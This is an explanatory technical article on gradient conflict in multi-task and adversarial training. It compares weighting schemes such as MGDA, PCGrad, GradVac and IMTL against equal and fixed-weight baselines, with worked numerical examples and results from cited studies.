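# Conflicting task gradients in robust training: MGDA, PCGrad, GradVac and IMTL compared with equal weights

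## Joint training, adversarial training and Pareto trade-offs

Multi-task learning trains one neural network on several objectives at once. A driving network, for instance, may have to label every pixel of a street scene and estimate how far away each pixel is. Each objective has a loss, which measures how badly the network does at it, and training changes the network's weights in small steps to lower the losses. A change that lowers one loss can raise another. Researchers have proposed many rules for reconciling these conflicts, including MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm), IMTL (impartial multi-task learning), PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients) and GradVac (gradient vaccine). The plain alternative is to train on the sum of the losses.

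A similar conflict arises when a single classifier is trained to be robust, meaning that it stays correct on inputs altered to fool it. This training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The losses on unaltered (clean) and altered (adversarial) inputs therefore behave like two tasks of the same network, and the rules from multi-task learning also apply to them.

### One network, several losses

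Most multi-task networks have a layout that *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes as an encoder with several heads. The encoder turns an input into an internal representation, and each task has its own small head that turns this representation into a prediction. The encoder's weights are called shared parameters because every task uses them, and they generally make up most of the network. Each head's weights belong to only one task.

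The usual training objective is the sum of the task losses, L = L1 + L2 + ... + Lm. To lower it, the training software computes the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters. Each head gets a gradient only from its own task's loss, so gradients can conflict only in the shared parameters, which get one from every loss. Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, the software can compute the combined gradient in a single backward pass through the network, without computing each task's gradient separately. Kurin and colleagues call minimizing this sum unitary scalarization. Averaging the losses instead of summing them only rescales the step, and "equal weights" covers both.

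The clean and adversarial losses of a single classifier normally use the same encoder and head, so every weight is a shared parameter.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier wrong. Researchers fix the maximum size of the change in advance, by convention, and call it the budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which means that each pixel's red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 255, may each move up or down by at most 8. A person would hardly notice, but when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) tested a normally trained network at this budget in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, its accuracy fell from 92.20% on clean test images to 0.00%.

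The standard tool for finding such perturbations is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses gradients too, but with respect to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label and α for the step size. The attack starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. Each step moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. PGD-10 uses ten such steps.

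Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote the goal as a min-max problem of finding the weights θ that minimise the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum for each batch of images, and the weights are then updated with an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem says that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives the right direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Its assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only approximately worst perturbations, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

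On CIFAR-10 they trained against seven PGD steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% under seven attack steps and 45.8% under twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means little unless it comes with the name of the attack, and a weak attack flatters the model. (Later work mostly checks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of stronger attacks.)

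### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy extends beyond that early experiment. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares each of 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy, 7.6 points below ordinary networks of matching architecture. The gap is 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The comparisons use published numbers from different training recipes, and many of the architecture matches are approximate. On CIFAR-10, the gap is similar (7.9 points) for the 41 models with exact matches.

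Tsipras and colleagues ran the more controlled comparison, using the same CIFAR-10 network under three training regimes and several budgets. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half adversarial images | Adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20 / 0.99 | 90.13 / 69.10 | 89.64 / 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 92.20 / 0.08 | 88.27 / 55.60 | 86.54 / 57.79 |
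| 8/255 | 92.20 / 0.00 | 84.72 / 37.56 | 79.57 / 41.93 |

The middle column shows a simple form of equal weighting, applied to the clean and adversarial losses. At 8/255, mixing in clean images raises clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points compared with purely adversarial training, so neither model is better on both measures.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy with a constructed example. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are mostly noise but shifted very slightly towards the correct label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single weak feature is almost useless, but their average is right more than 99% of the time because averaging removes most of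 the noise and preserves the shift. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift in all of them, which makes a classifier that relies on the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate on both clean and perturbed inputs.

They also prove that, in this example, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. So 96% clean accuracy allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 99% allows at most 19%. More data cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the distribution itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for a different model, showing that even with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess of clean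 error, except in one special case where the excess vanishes.

It is less certain how closely photographs resemble such constructions. Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits, but this is only suggestive evidence. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training examples are scarce, so it usually, but not always, lowers clean accuracy. The clean accuracy attainable at a given level of robustness can also improve over time. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, well ahead of the 2017 network on both. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists additional unlabelled data among the methods earlier researchers used to improve the trade-off.

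Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seems to have a ceiling near 90%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to how robust accuracy grows with model size and data, and the curves flatten near that level. From a small test with people, they estimate that human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some attacked images no longer match their labels.

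### Pareto optimal, Pareto front, Pareto stationary

If one model has better clean accuracy and another has better robust accuracy, we can't say which is better overall without deciding how much each task matters, as Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*. Even without that decision, we can discard any model that is worse than another on one accuracy and no better on the other.

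Each possible setting of a network's weights can be plotted as a point, with loss 1 on the horizontal axis and loss 2 on the vertical axis, so points nearer the lower left corner are better. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. For example, if models A, B and C have losses (0.3, 0.8), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7), B dominates C because both of its losses are lower, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the lower loss 1 and B has the lower loss 2. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that the Pareto-optimal settings reach. The front forms the lower left edge of the plotted points. In plots of accuracy, where higher is better, it forms the upper right edge.

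On such a plot, a training method can move a model along the front, lowering one loss while raising the other, which a different choice of weights might also have done. It can also reach a point that dominates those reached by other methods. The two are easy to confuse, but only the second is an improvement whatever the user's priorities.

Nobody can check directly whether a large network is Pareto optimal, since that would mean comparing it with every other setting of its parameters, so optimisation theory uses a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary if some convex combination of the task gradients (a weighted sum with non-negative weights that add up to 1) is zero. For example, gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Kurin and colleagues describe the same condition as the absence of any direction that, to first order, lowers all the losses at once.

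Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto stationary, but the converse depends on the shape of the losses. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) restates the classical result that a Pareto-stationary point is Pareto optimal if all the losses are strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. If the losses are merely convex, the point is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other point has a lower value for every loss.

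The losses of deep networks are not convex, so a Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal. Suppose two losses depend on a single weight, and each has a shallow valley on the left and a much deeper one on the right. If the minima of the two left-hand valleys lie slightly apart, the gradients have opposite signs everywhere between them, so some convex combination of the gradients is zero and every point there is Pareto stationary. Yet the deep valleys on the right contain points where both losses are lower. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation via Predictive-Gradient Catalysts* (2026) describes such stationary points as locally efficient yet globally dominated. A point is also Pareto stationary whenever one task's gradient is zero, because a weight of 1 on that task satisfies the definition, however high the other losses are.

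Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, that gradient training on several non-convex losses generally converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where some convex combination of the task gradients is zero. This includes training with equal weights, because the average of the task gradients is a convex combination and is zero wherever the gradient of the summed loss is zero. A proof that a scheme converges to Pareto stationarity is therefore no evidence that it reaches a better point than the plain sum does.

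### Gradient conflict

The schemes differ from equal weights in what they do during training, and most of the argument for them starts from single steps. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), who introduced PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two task gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which is equivalent to a negative inner product or an angle greater than 90 degrees.

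A network with only two shared parameters is enough to see what follows. Let the gradients of its two losses be

g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1).

The gradients conflict because their inner product, 4 · (−1) + 0 · 1 = −4, is negative. Their lengths are 4 and 1.41, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.71 and the angle is 135 degrees.

Equal weighting steps against the average gradient, (1.5, 0.5). A small step of size η against a direction d changes each loss by roughly −η times the inner product of its gradient with d. The average has inner product 6 with g1 and −1 with g2, so with η = 0.1, loss 1 falls by about 0.6 and loss 2 rises by about 0.1. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same approximation in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* to explain why training a language model on one language can damage its performance in another.

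The step lowers the sum of the losses by 0.5, which is the aim of equal weighting. But a step against (1, 2) would have lowered both losses, since that direction has inner product 4 with g1 and 1 with g2. The point is therefore not Pareto stationary, even though the gradients conflict. Gradients often conflict during training, but a point with two non-zero gradients is Pareto stationary only if they point in exactly opposite directions.

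Loss 2 rises in this example largely because the gradients have unequal lengths. The inner product of g2 with the sum g1 + g2 splits into the squared length of g2, which is 2, and the cross term, which is −4. *CORD* (2026), a method for training language-model agents on two signals at once, uses the same split and locates gradient conflict in the negative cross term, which reduces the progress each loss would make on its own. Loss 2 rises only when the cross term outweighs the squared length, as it does here. Shrinking g1 to the length of g2, while keeping the angle, changes the cross term to −1.41, so both losses fall. The sum of two gradients of equal length never raises either loss to first order, whatever the angle between them.

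Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and curvature is high, meaning that the gradients change quickly during a step. A linear estimate of the step's effect then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

Clean and adversarial gradients also form such a pair, and *ExGrad* is one of several recent methods that treat them as interfering with each other. The arithmetic doesn't show whether schemes that avoid steps like the one above produce better or more robust models, because a rise of 0.1 in one loss at one step may be gone a hundred steps later. Experiments outside robustness have had mixed results. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on eight languages with conflict-aware updates and gained 0.8 to 1.8 points,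 averaged over those languages, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on balanced data. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found no gain over weighted sums of the losses with well-chosen weights. For robust models, a lower adversarial loss on the training images must also translate into higher accuracy on unseen images under attacks stronger than the one used in training.

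## Choosing the losses and measuring whether their gradients conflict

Adversarial training can double the number of losses, because each task may have an adversarial loss as well as a clean one. A driving network that labels pixels and estimates depth can therefore have up to four. Researchers have to decide which of these losses to train on and which the perturbations should increase before they can measure gradient conflict.

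### Which task the perturbations target

All tasks can share one perturbed image, but PGD needs a single loss to increase, which can be the loss of one task or the sum of several. *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared these options on CIFAR-10. The target task was ten-class classification, and the network also learned an auxiliary task, used only during training to help the target task. In the auxiliary task Jigsaw, the network predicts the arrangement of an image's 16 shuffled pieces. In Rotation it predicts the angle of a turned image, and in Macro it separates vehicles from animals.

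The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10, as percentages on the ten-class task. Training used ten-step perturbations at 8/255. Without an auxiliary task, the same training gave 74.49 / 39.09.

| Auxiliary task | Perturbations target the ten-class task | Perturbations target both tasks | Perturbations target the auxiliary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 43.99 / 32.95 | 32.20 / 17.20 | 79.70 / 1.64 |
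| Rotation | 56.51 / 36.13 | 44.90 / 24.80 | 86.03 / 12.22 |
| Macro | 73.70 / 48.38 | 75.20 / 36.50 | 83.98 / 41.98 |

Training against perturbations that target only the ten-class task gave the highest robust accuracy in every row. Perturbations that must also raise the auxiliary loss probably use part of a fixed budget on a task that the test does not measure. Perturbations aimed only at Jigsaw left the classifier with almost no robustness. Macro behaves differently because its labels follow from the ten classes, so a perturbation that turns a vehicle into an animal also changes the class. Training against attacks on Macro alone beat training without an auxiliary task on both measures, at least under PGD-10. Jigsaw and Rotation never did, so the choice of auxiliary task matters at least as much as the target of the attack.

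### Whether extra tasks add robustness

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Mao, Gupta and colleagues argued that training on more tasks can itself make a network more robust. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues restate their theorem in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), which tests it. The theorem concerns an attacker who tries to raise the average loss of M tasks. A small perturbation can raise a loss by an amount proportional to the length of its gradient with respect to the input. If the tasks' input gradients are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average. When all tasks have equally variable gradients and every pair has correlation ρ, the result simplifies to

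vulnerability ≈ K · √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M),

where K depends on the budget and the tasks. Four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0) are half as vulnerable as one, while four tasks with identical gradients (ρ = 1) gain nothing. The theorem covers only the average loss, so it gives no protection to a single task that the attacker singles out.

Ghamizi and colleagues trained 935 models on combinations of 11 tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images with labels for many vision tasks. These tasks have different error measures, so they compared models by the relative rise in error under attack. A value of 5.74 means the error grew by 574%. The benefit that Mao and colleagues reported appeared under L2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation. Under attacks with a per-pixel limit, the kind used for CIFAR-10 above, extra tasks did not reliably help. With two larger encoders, ResNet50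 and ResNet152, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task.

Ghamizi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how vulnerable the tasks are. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task raises the vulnerability of the joint loss by at most the budget times the sum of the gradient lengths of the new task and the most vulnerable existing task. The bound does not depend on the number of tasks. In the combinations they examined, most of the increase came when they added semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel.

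They also tried changing the task weights. Under 25 steps of PGD, a depth-estimation model with segmentation as its auxiliary task had a vulnerability of 5.74 with equal weights and 1.25 with weights tuned to stop one task from dominating. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adapts its step size, the figures were 17.17 and 18.27. The tuned weights had made harmful perturbations harder for PGD to find but had not removed them, an effect called gradient masking.

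Auto-PGD, the stronger attack, can reverse the apparent effect of an auxiliary task. For a model that detects occlusion edges, where one object hides another, every auxiliary task lowered vulnerability under PGD, from 22.57 to between 12.93 and 19.29, but raised it under Auto-PGD, from 81.77 to between 135.4 and 171.8. For each of the other four main tasks, at least one auxiliary task still lowered vulnerability under Auto-PGD, though by only 0.01 for segmentation. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that choosing less vulnerable auxiliary tasks is the only dependable remedy, but the results for occlusion edges suggest that a suitable one may not always be available.

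Testing every combination takes a lot of compute. In one study, vulnerability in the small ResNet18 encoder correlated at 0.94 with vulnerability in ResNet50, so small models can help screen candidates. Part of this correlation may reflect large differences between the main tasks.

### Attacking every task at once

An attacker who wants to damage several tasks can raise the sum of their losses, but the task with the largest input gradient then tends to determine the perturbation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, aim instead for the largest average relative rise in the losses. To first order, this means moving each pixel in the direction

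sign( ∇ₓL1/L1 + ∇ₓL2/L2 + ... ).

Suppose loss 1 is 2 and its gradient with respect to one pixel is 4, while loss 2 is 0.1 and its gradient is −1. The summed gradient is 3, so an attack on the sum increases the pixel value. The dynamic gradient balancing attack (DGBA) divides each gradient by its loss before summing, which gives 4/2 − 1/0.1 = −8, so it decreases the pixel value.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks: segmentation, depth and surface normals (the direction each surface faces). Their networks ranged from fully separate models to a single encoder for all tasks. The table gives the average relative worsening, in per cent, over the three tasks under PGD at a budget of 8.

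| Attack | Separate networks | One shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 28.18 | 46.65 |
| Normals only | 18.23 | 53.36 |
| Depth only | 62.14 | 105.74 |
| Sum of the losses | 50.52 | 58.79 |
| DGBA | 73.41 | 88.51 |

DGBA was the strongest attack on seven of the eight networks in the main comparison. On the eighth, the shared encoder, attacking depth alone did more damage on average than attacking all tasks together. A careful robustness test of a multi-task network should therefore include attacks on single tasks as well as on all of them together.

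Zhang and colleagues also conclude that sharing more parameters makes a network more vulnerable. Attacks on one task do more damage to the others when the tasks share an encoder. An attack on segmentation did 2% as much relative damage to the other tasks as to segmentation when the networks were separate, and 46% as much when the encoder was fully shared. The evidence on overall damage is less consistent. On NYUv2, DGBA did more damage to two networks that shared very few parameters than to the fully shared one. On Tiny-Taskonomy, which has five tasks, full sharing reduced DGBA's damage from 274% to 196%.

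Adversarial training helped greatly whichever loss it targeted. For the shared encoder on NYUv2, training against attacks on normals alone reduced the damage from DGBA from 88.51% to 29.26%. Training against attacks on the summed loss reduced it to 16.62%, and training against DGBA reduced it to 16.64%. Someone who needs all the tasks to be robust can therefore start by training with perturbations that raise the summed loss, and keep DGBA for testing.

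### Input gradients and parameter gradients

PGD follows the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, and training follows the gradient with respect to the parameters. MGDA, PCGrad and the other weighting schemes combine parameter gradients, so they affect vulnerability only indirectly, by changing the network that training produces.

The gradients of two losses can conflict at the input but agree on the encoder's weights. Take an input with two pixels, (x1, x2), and a linear encoder that outputs h = (x1, 3x2). Suppose the gradient with respect to h is (2, 1) for loss 1 and (1, −1) for loss 2. By the chain rule, the input gradients are (2, 3) and (1, −3), with an inner product of −7. The gradients on the encoder's four weights have an inner product of (2·1 − 1·1)(x1² + x2²), which is positive for any non-zero input. An attacker who changes the input to raise one loss may therefore lower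 the other, while a small gradient descent step on the encoder's weights for either loss lowers both.

In their work on GAT, Ghamizi and colleagues derive a formula for vulnerability from input gradients. The attacker raises a weighted sum of two losses, a1·L1 + a2·L2, with an L2 perturbation of size C. To first order, the sum rises by C times the length of a1·r1 + a2·r2, where r1 and r2 are the input gradients. If these average to zero over the dataset, the mean squared length is

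a1²s1² + a2²s2² + 2·a1·a2·Cov,

where s1² and s2² are the variances of the two gradients and Cov is their covariance. Taking the square root and pulling out the first two terms gives

vulnerability ≈ C · √(a1²s1² + a2²s2²) · √(1 + 2·a1·a2·Cov / (a1²s1² + a2²s2²)).

Ghamizi and colleagues treat everything before the last square root as a constant and state that vulnerability is proportional to that root. With unit weights and variances, covariances of 0.8, 0 and −0.5 give roots of 1.34, 1 and 0.71. So for a fixed pair of weights, conflict between the input gradients makes the joint loss harder to attack.

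But the dropped constant depends on the weights, so the short formula alone cannot rank different weightings. With the same unit variances and covariance of 0.8, and weights that add up to 1, it gives 1.34 for equal weights and 1.08 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the unequal weights look safer. The full expression with C = 1 gives 0.95 and 0.98, which reverses the order.

There are other reasons not to choose weights with this formula. Training with new weights changes the variances and the covariance. If the attacker targets only task 1, the covariance is irrelevant and the outcome depends on the size of r1. The derivation also assumes an L2 attack, because squared lengths split into variances and covariances. Under a per-pixel budget, the relevant length is the sum of absolute values, which does not split this way. The 2022 experiments found that extra tasks did not reliably help against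 per-pixel attacks.

### Measuring conflict during training

Measuring gradient conflict in the parameters starts with holding the network's weights fixed and drawing a mini-batch, the small random sample of images used for one training update. PGD then produces perturbed copies of the images, and a separate backward pass for each loss gives its gradient. The comparison should use only the gradient entries for the shared parameters, taken before the optimiser applies momentum or rescales them.

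Yu and colleagues define three measures for a pair of gradients g1 and g2 with angle φ between them:

- the cosine, cos φ = g1·g2 / (‖g1‖ ‖g2‖)
- the magnitude similarity, Φ = 2‖g1‖ ‖g2‖ / (‖g1‖² + ‖g2‖²), which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge
- the curvature bounding measure, ξ = (1 − cos²φ) · ‖g1 − g2‖² / ‖g1 + g2‖²

CA-AT, a method for combining the clean and adversarial gradients of one classifier, instead folds angle and length into a single number.

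For the earlier example, g1 = (4, 0) and g2 = (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.71. The squared lengths are 16 and 2, so Φ = 2 · 4 · 1.41 / 18 = 0.63. The difference (5, −1) has squared length 26 and the sum (3, 1) has squared length 10, so ξ = 0.5 · 26/10 = 1.3.

Despite its name, ξ contains no second derivatives and does not measure curvature. It comes from a theorem about what Yu and colleagues call the "tragic triad" of conflicting gradients, unequal lengths and high curvature. The theorem compares one step of PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient, with one step on the plain sum. PCGrad reaches a summed loss at least as low if

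1. cos φ ≤ −Φ,
2. ℓ ≥ ξ·L, and
3. the step size is at least 2 / (ℓ − ξ·L).

L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient of the summed loss changes, and ℓ is a lower limit on the curvature along the plain step. The first condition requires stronger conflict when the gradients are closer in length. The example pair meets it, since −0.71 is below −0.63. The second condition fails whenever ξ is above 1, as it is here, because ℓ can never exceed L. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, PCGrad might still do better on this pair, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

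Multiplying a loss by a positive weight leaves the cosine unchanged but alters the other two measures. Scaling g1 down to the length of g2 raises Φ to 1 and ξ from 1.3 to 2.9, even though a plain step then lowers both losses. The gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions but have ξ = 0, so a low ξ does not show that two tasks agree.

Conflict also changes during training. Yu and colleagues followed two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button, over the first 100 iterations. Among iterations with conflicting gradients, the first condition held most of the time until the network trained with PCGrad began to learn the second task, and then held less often. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the triad obstructs learning, but progress on the second task could instead have changed the gradients.

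A single measurement can therefore be misleading. A workable plan is to pause training once per epoch (one pass through the training data), measure the cosine between the loss gradients on a few dozen mini-batches with the weights frozen, and record the mean, the spread and the share of negative values.

Mini-batch noise affects all of these numbers. Each mini-batch gradient is the true gradient, taken over the whole dataset, plus noise from the choice of images. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, their inner product is correct on average, but the noise inflates both lengths, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If the noise in each gradient has nine times the squared length of the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.71 is measured as roughly −0.07. If the true inner product is zero, the two gradients will conflict by chance in about half of all mini-batches.

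Clean and adversarial losses are usually computed on the same images, so the noise in their gradients is correlated. An unusual image probably shifts both gradients in similar directions, which would hide some of the conflict. Averaging each gradient over many mini-batches before computing the cosine removes most of the noise and shows whether the losses themselves conflict. The share of mini-batches with conflicting gradients instead measures how often a scheme such as PCGrad would change the update.

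### What the measures predict

Ghamizi and colleagues correlated the three measures with the robust accuracy of multi-task models. Among adversarially trained models, the correlation was −0.86 for ξ and −0.87 for what they label the "gradient cosine angle". Among ordinarily trained models, only ξ correlated negatively with robust accuracy, at −0.45.

These correlations are strong but hard to interpret, because Ghamizi and colleagues do not say whether they used input or parameter gradients, or whether they plotted the angle or its cosine. The possible readings lead to opposite advice. If −0.87 is the correlation with the angle between parameter gradients, models with more conflict were less robust, which would favour schemes that reduce conflict. If it is the correlation with the cosine between input gradients, models with more agreement were less robust, as the vulnerability formula implies.

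The result for ξ suggests that the second measure is the angle φ rather than its cosine. For gradients of equal length, ξ simplifies to (1 − cos φ)², which falls as the cosine rises, so negative correlations for both measures would be consistent only if the second is the angle. This evidence is weak because the relationship does not hold when the lengths are very different.

Ghamizi and colleagues interpret the correlation for ξ as a sign that flatter loss landscapes make models more robust, and GAT adds ξ to the training loss as a penalty. The correlation is poor evidence for that explanation because ξ does not measure curvature. A correlation across finished models also does not show that changing one model's gradients would make that model more robust.

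Clearer evidence on how often gradients conflict comes from outside robust training. Phan, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multi-task Learning via Seeking Task-based Flat Regions*, trained a network to classify both the handwritten digit and the item of clothing in combined images. Under ordinary training, the share of conflicting gradient pairs rose to more than 50%. About half would conflict by chance, so this figure does not establish that the two tasks conflict.

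Phan and colleagues then trained towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the losses. The share of conflicts fell almost to zero, but average accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the weighting scheme. The best result was 93.54%, slightly below the 93.91% of separate networks. Some of the gain may be due to flatness itself, which also helps networks with a single task.

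### Whether conflict does harm

Frequent conflict late in training may mean that the network has reached a compromise between the losses. At a minimum of the summed loss, two non-zero gradients cancel exactly, so their cosine is −1. This is true even at the best possible compromise between a clean and an adversarial loss, so a large angle does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong.

Conflicting gradients can even indicate useful training data. Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, studied how to choose which images people should label next for a network that classifies images, detects objects and outlines them. They trained the network on 1% of the data and then examined 1,000 further images. Images that produced more conflict between the tasks' gradients tended to give larger reductions in loss after training. With the same optimiser, a selection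 rule that penalised conflict improved on random selection by 5.9%, compared with 7.6% for a rule that ignored conflict.

Conflict may still be harmful during an update. When Jung and colleagues kept their full selection method but replaced the standard optimiser with PCGrad, the improvement over random selection grew from 8.2% to 10.5%. Their results suggest it is better to keep the conflicting images and handle the conflict in the training step. None of these experiments involved adversarial perturbations.

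Theoretical work also suggests that the cost of conflict depends on the shape of the losses. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, consider a network that trains on K tasks drawn at random from a larger population and must do well on the whole population. For a network with a single parameter, their result for the expected excess loss reduces to

s² / (2Kh) + σ²h / 2,

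where s² is the variance of the task gradients at the best parameter value, h is the average curvature there, and σ is the size of random disturbances to the parameter. With K = 5 and s² = 1, the first term is 1 when h = 0.1 and 0.01 when h = 10. The same disagreement between tasks costs a hundred times more in the flatter valley, because the minimum moves further when the sample of tasks changes. The second term grows with curvature instead. Ballas and Diou show with quadratic losses that either term can be large while the other is small, so low disagreement does not guarantee a low excess loss, and neither does flatness.

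Their first term arises because the training tasks are a random sample. The clean and adversarial losses of one classifier are a fixed pair, so the term does not apply to them directly. Determining whether conflict between those two losses reduces accuracy requires experiments that train the same network with and without a scheme that reduces the conflict.

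## Equal and fixed weights as the baseline

The simplest baseline for a weighting scheme is equal weights. A stronger one is a set of models trained on weighted sums such as w·L1 + (1 − w)·L2, each with a different w fixed before training. Several schemes that had seemed to beat equal weights no longer did when other researchers tuned the schemes and the baseline equally carefully.

### Building the baseline

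Tuning starts with equal task weights, the learning rate and regularization. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Regularization limits overfitting, usually through weight decay (which pulls the network's weights towards zero), dropout (which switches off random units during training) and early stopping (which keeps the model from the epoch that does best on held-out validation data).

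The next step is a sweep over fixed weights, which for two losses can run w from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The weights can always add up to 1, because under plain gradient descent doubling both has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Changing w also changes the length of the combined gradient, so each value of w needs its own search over learning rates. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models for each pair of tasks, combining nine weightings with six learning rates. The scheme under test should get a search over the same learning rates and regularization settings.

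Xin and colleagues simulated searches over three learning rates, each ten times the previous one, and varied the starting value. The best result from each search varied six to seven times as much across starting values as results did across random seeds at a fixed learning rate. When methods are tuned with such a coarse search, a gain well outside the variation between seeds may therefore reflect only a lucky choice of learning rates.

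### What separate gradients cost

Equal and fixed weights both need only one backward pass per update. MGDA and IMTL recompute the task weights at every step, while PCGrad and GradVac change gradient directions. All four methods need a separate gradient for each loss. This generally takes one backward pass per task, and storing the gradients multiplies gradient memory by the number of tasks.

On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, Kurin and colleagues found that PCGrad took about 35 times as long as equal weights. MGDA and IMTL took at most 2.4 times as long, because the versions tested used gradients with respect to the encoder's output, which avoided repeated passes through the encoder. On 50 simulated robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with either PCGrad or MGDA.

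The extra time could be used to train a larger network instead. In a translation experiment with two tasks, Xin and colleagues measured 11.5 training steps per second for a weighted sum and 4.8 for MGDA. A network four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both tasks. But a full sweep of nine runs with fixed weights takes longer than one run of MGDA at these speeds, so only equal weights clearly save time over a single run of a scheme.

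Some newer schemes avoid separate passes. FAMO adjusts the task weights using only the loss values, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) presents a method that matches or beats MGDA and PCGrad on small image benchmarks without additional computation.

Computing separate gradients for the clean and adversarial losses of one classifier takes more memory than computing the gradient of their sum, but hardly any more computation. The two losses come from different versions of the images, so the network must process both versions forwards and backwards in either case. PGD-10 also adds ten passes per batch under every weighting rule. Saving computation is therefore a strong reason to use equal weights when many tasks share the same images, but a weak one for a clean and adversarial pair.

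### What a sweep of fixed weights can reach

A parameter setting that minimises a weighted sum of the losses with positive weights is Pareto optimal, because any setting that dominated it would have a lower sum. If the losses are convex, every Pareto optimal setting also minimises a weighted sum for some non-negative weights.

For example, let L1 = θ² and L2 = (θ − 1)², where θ is the network's only parameter. Setting the derivative of w·L1 + (1 − w)·L2 to zero gives θ = 1 − w. As w runs from 0 to 1, θ takes every value between 0 and 1, and these are exactly the Pareto-optimal values. Xin and colleagues conclude that with convex losses no scheme can outperform training to convergence with well-chosen fixed weights.

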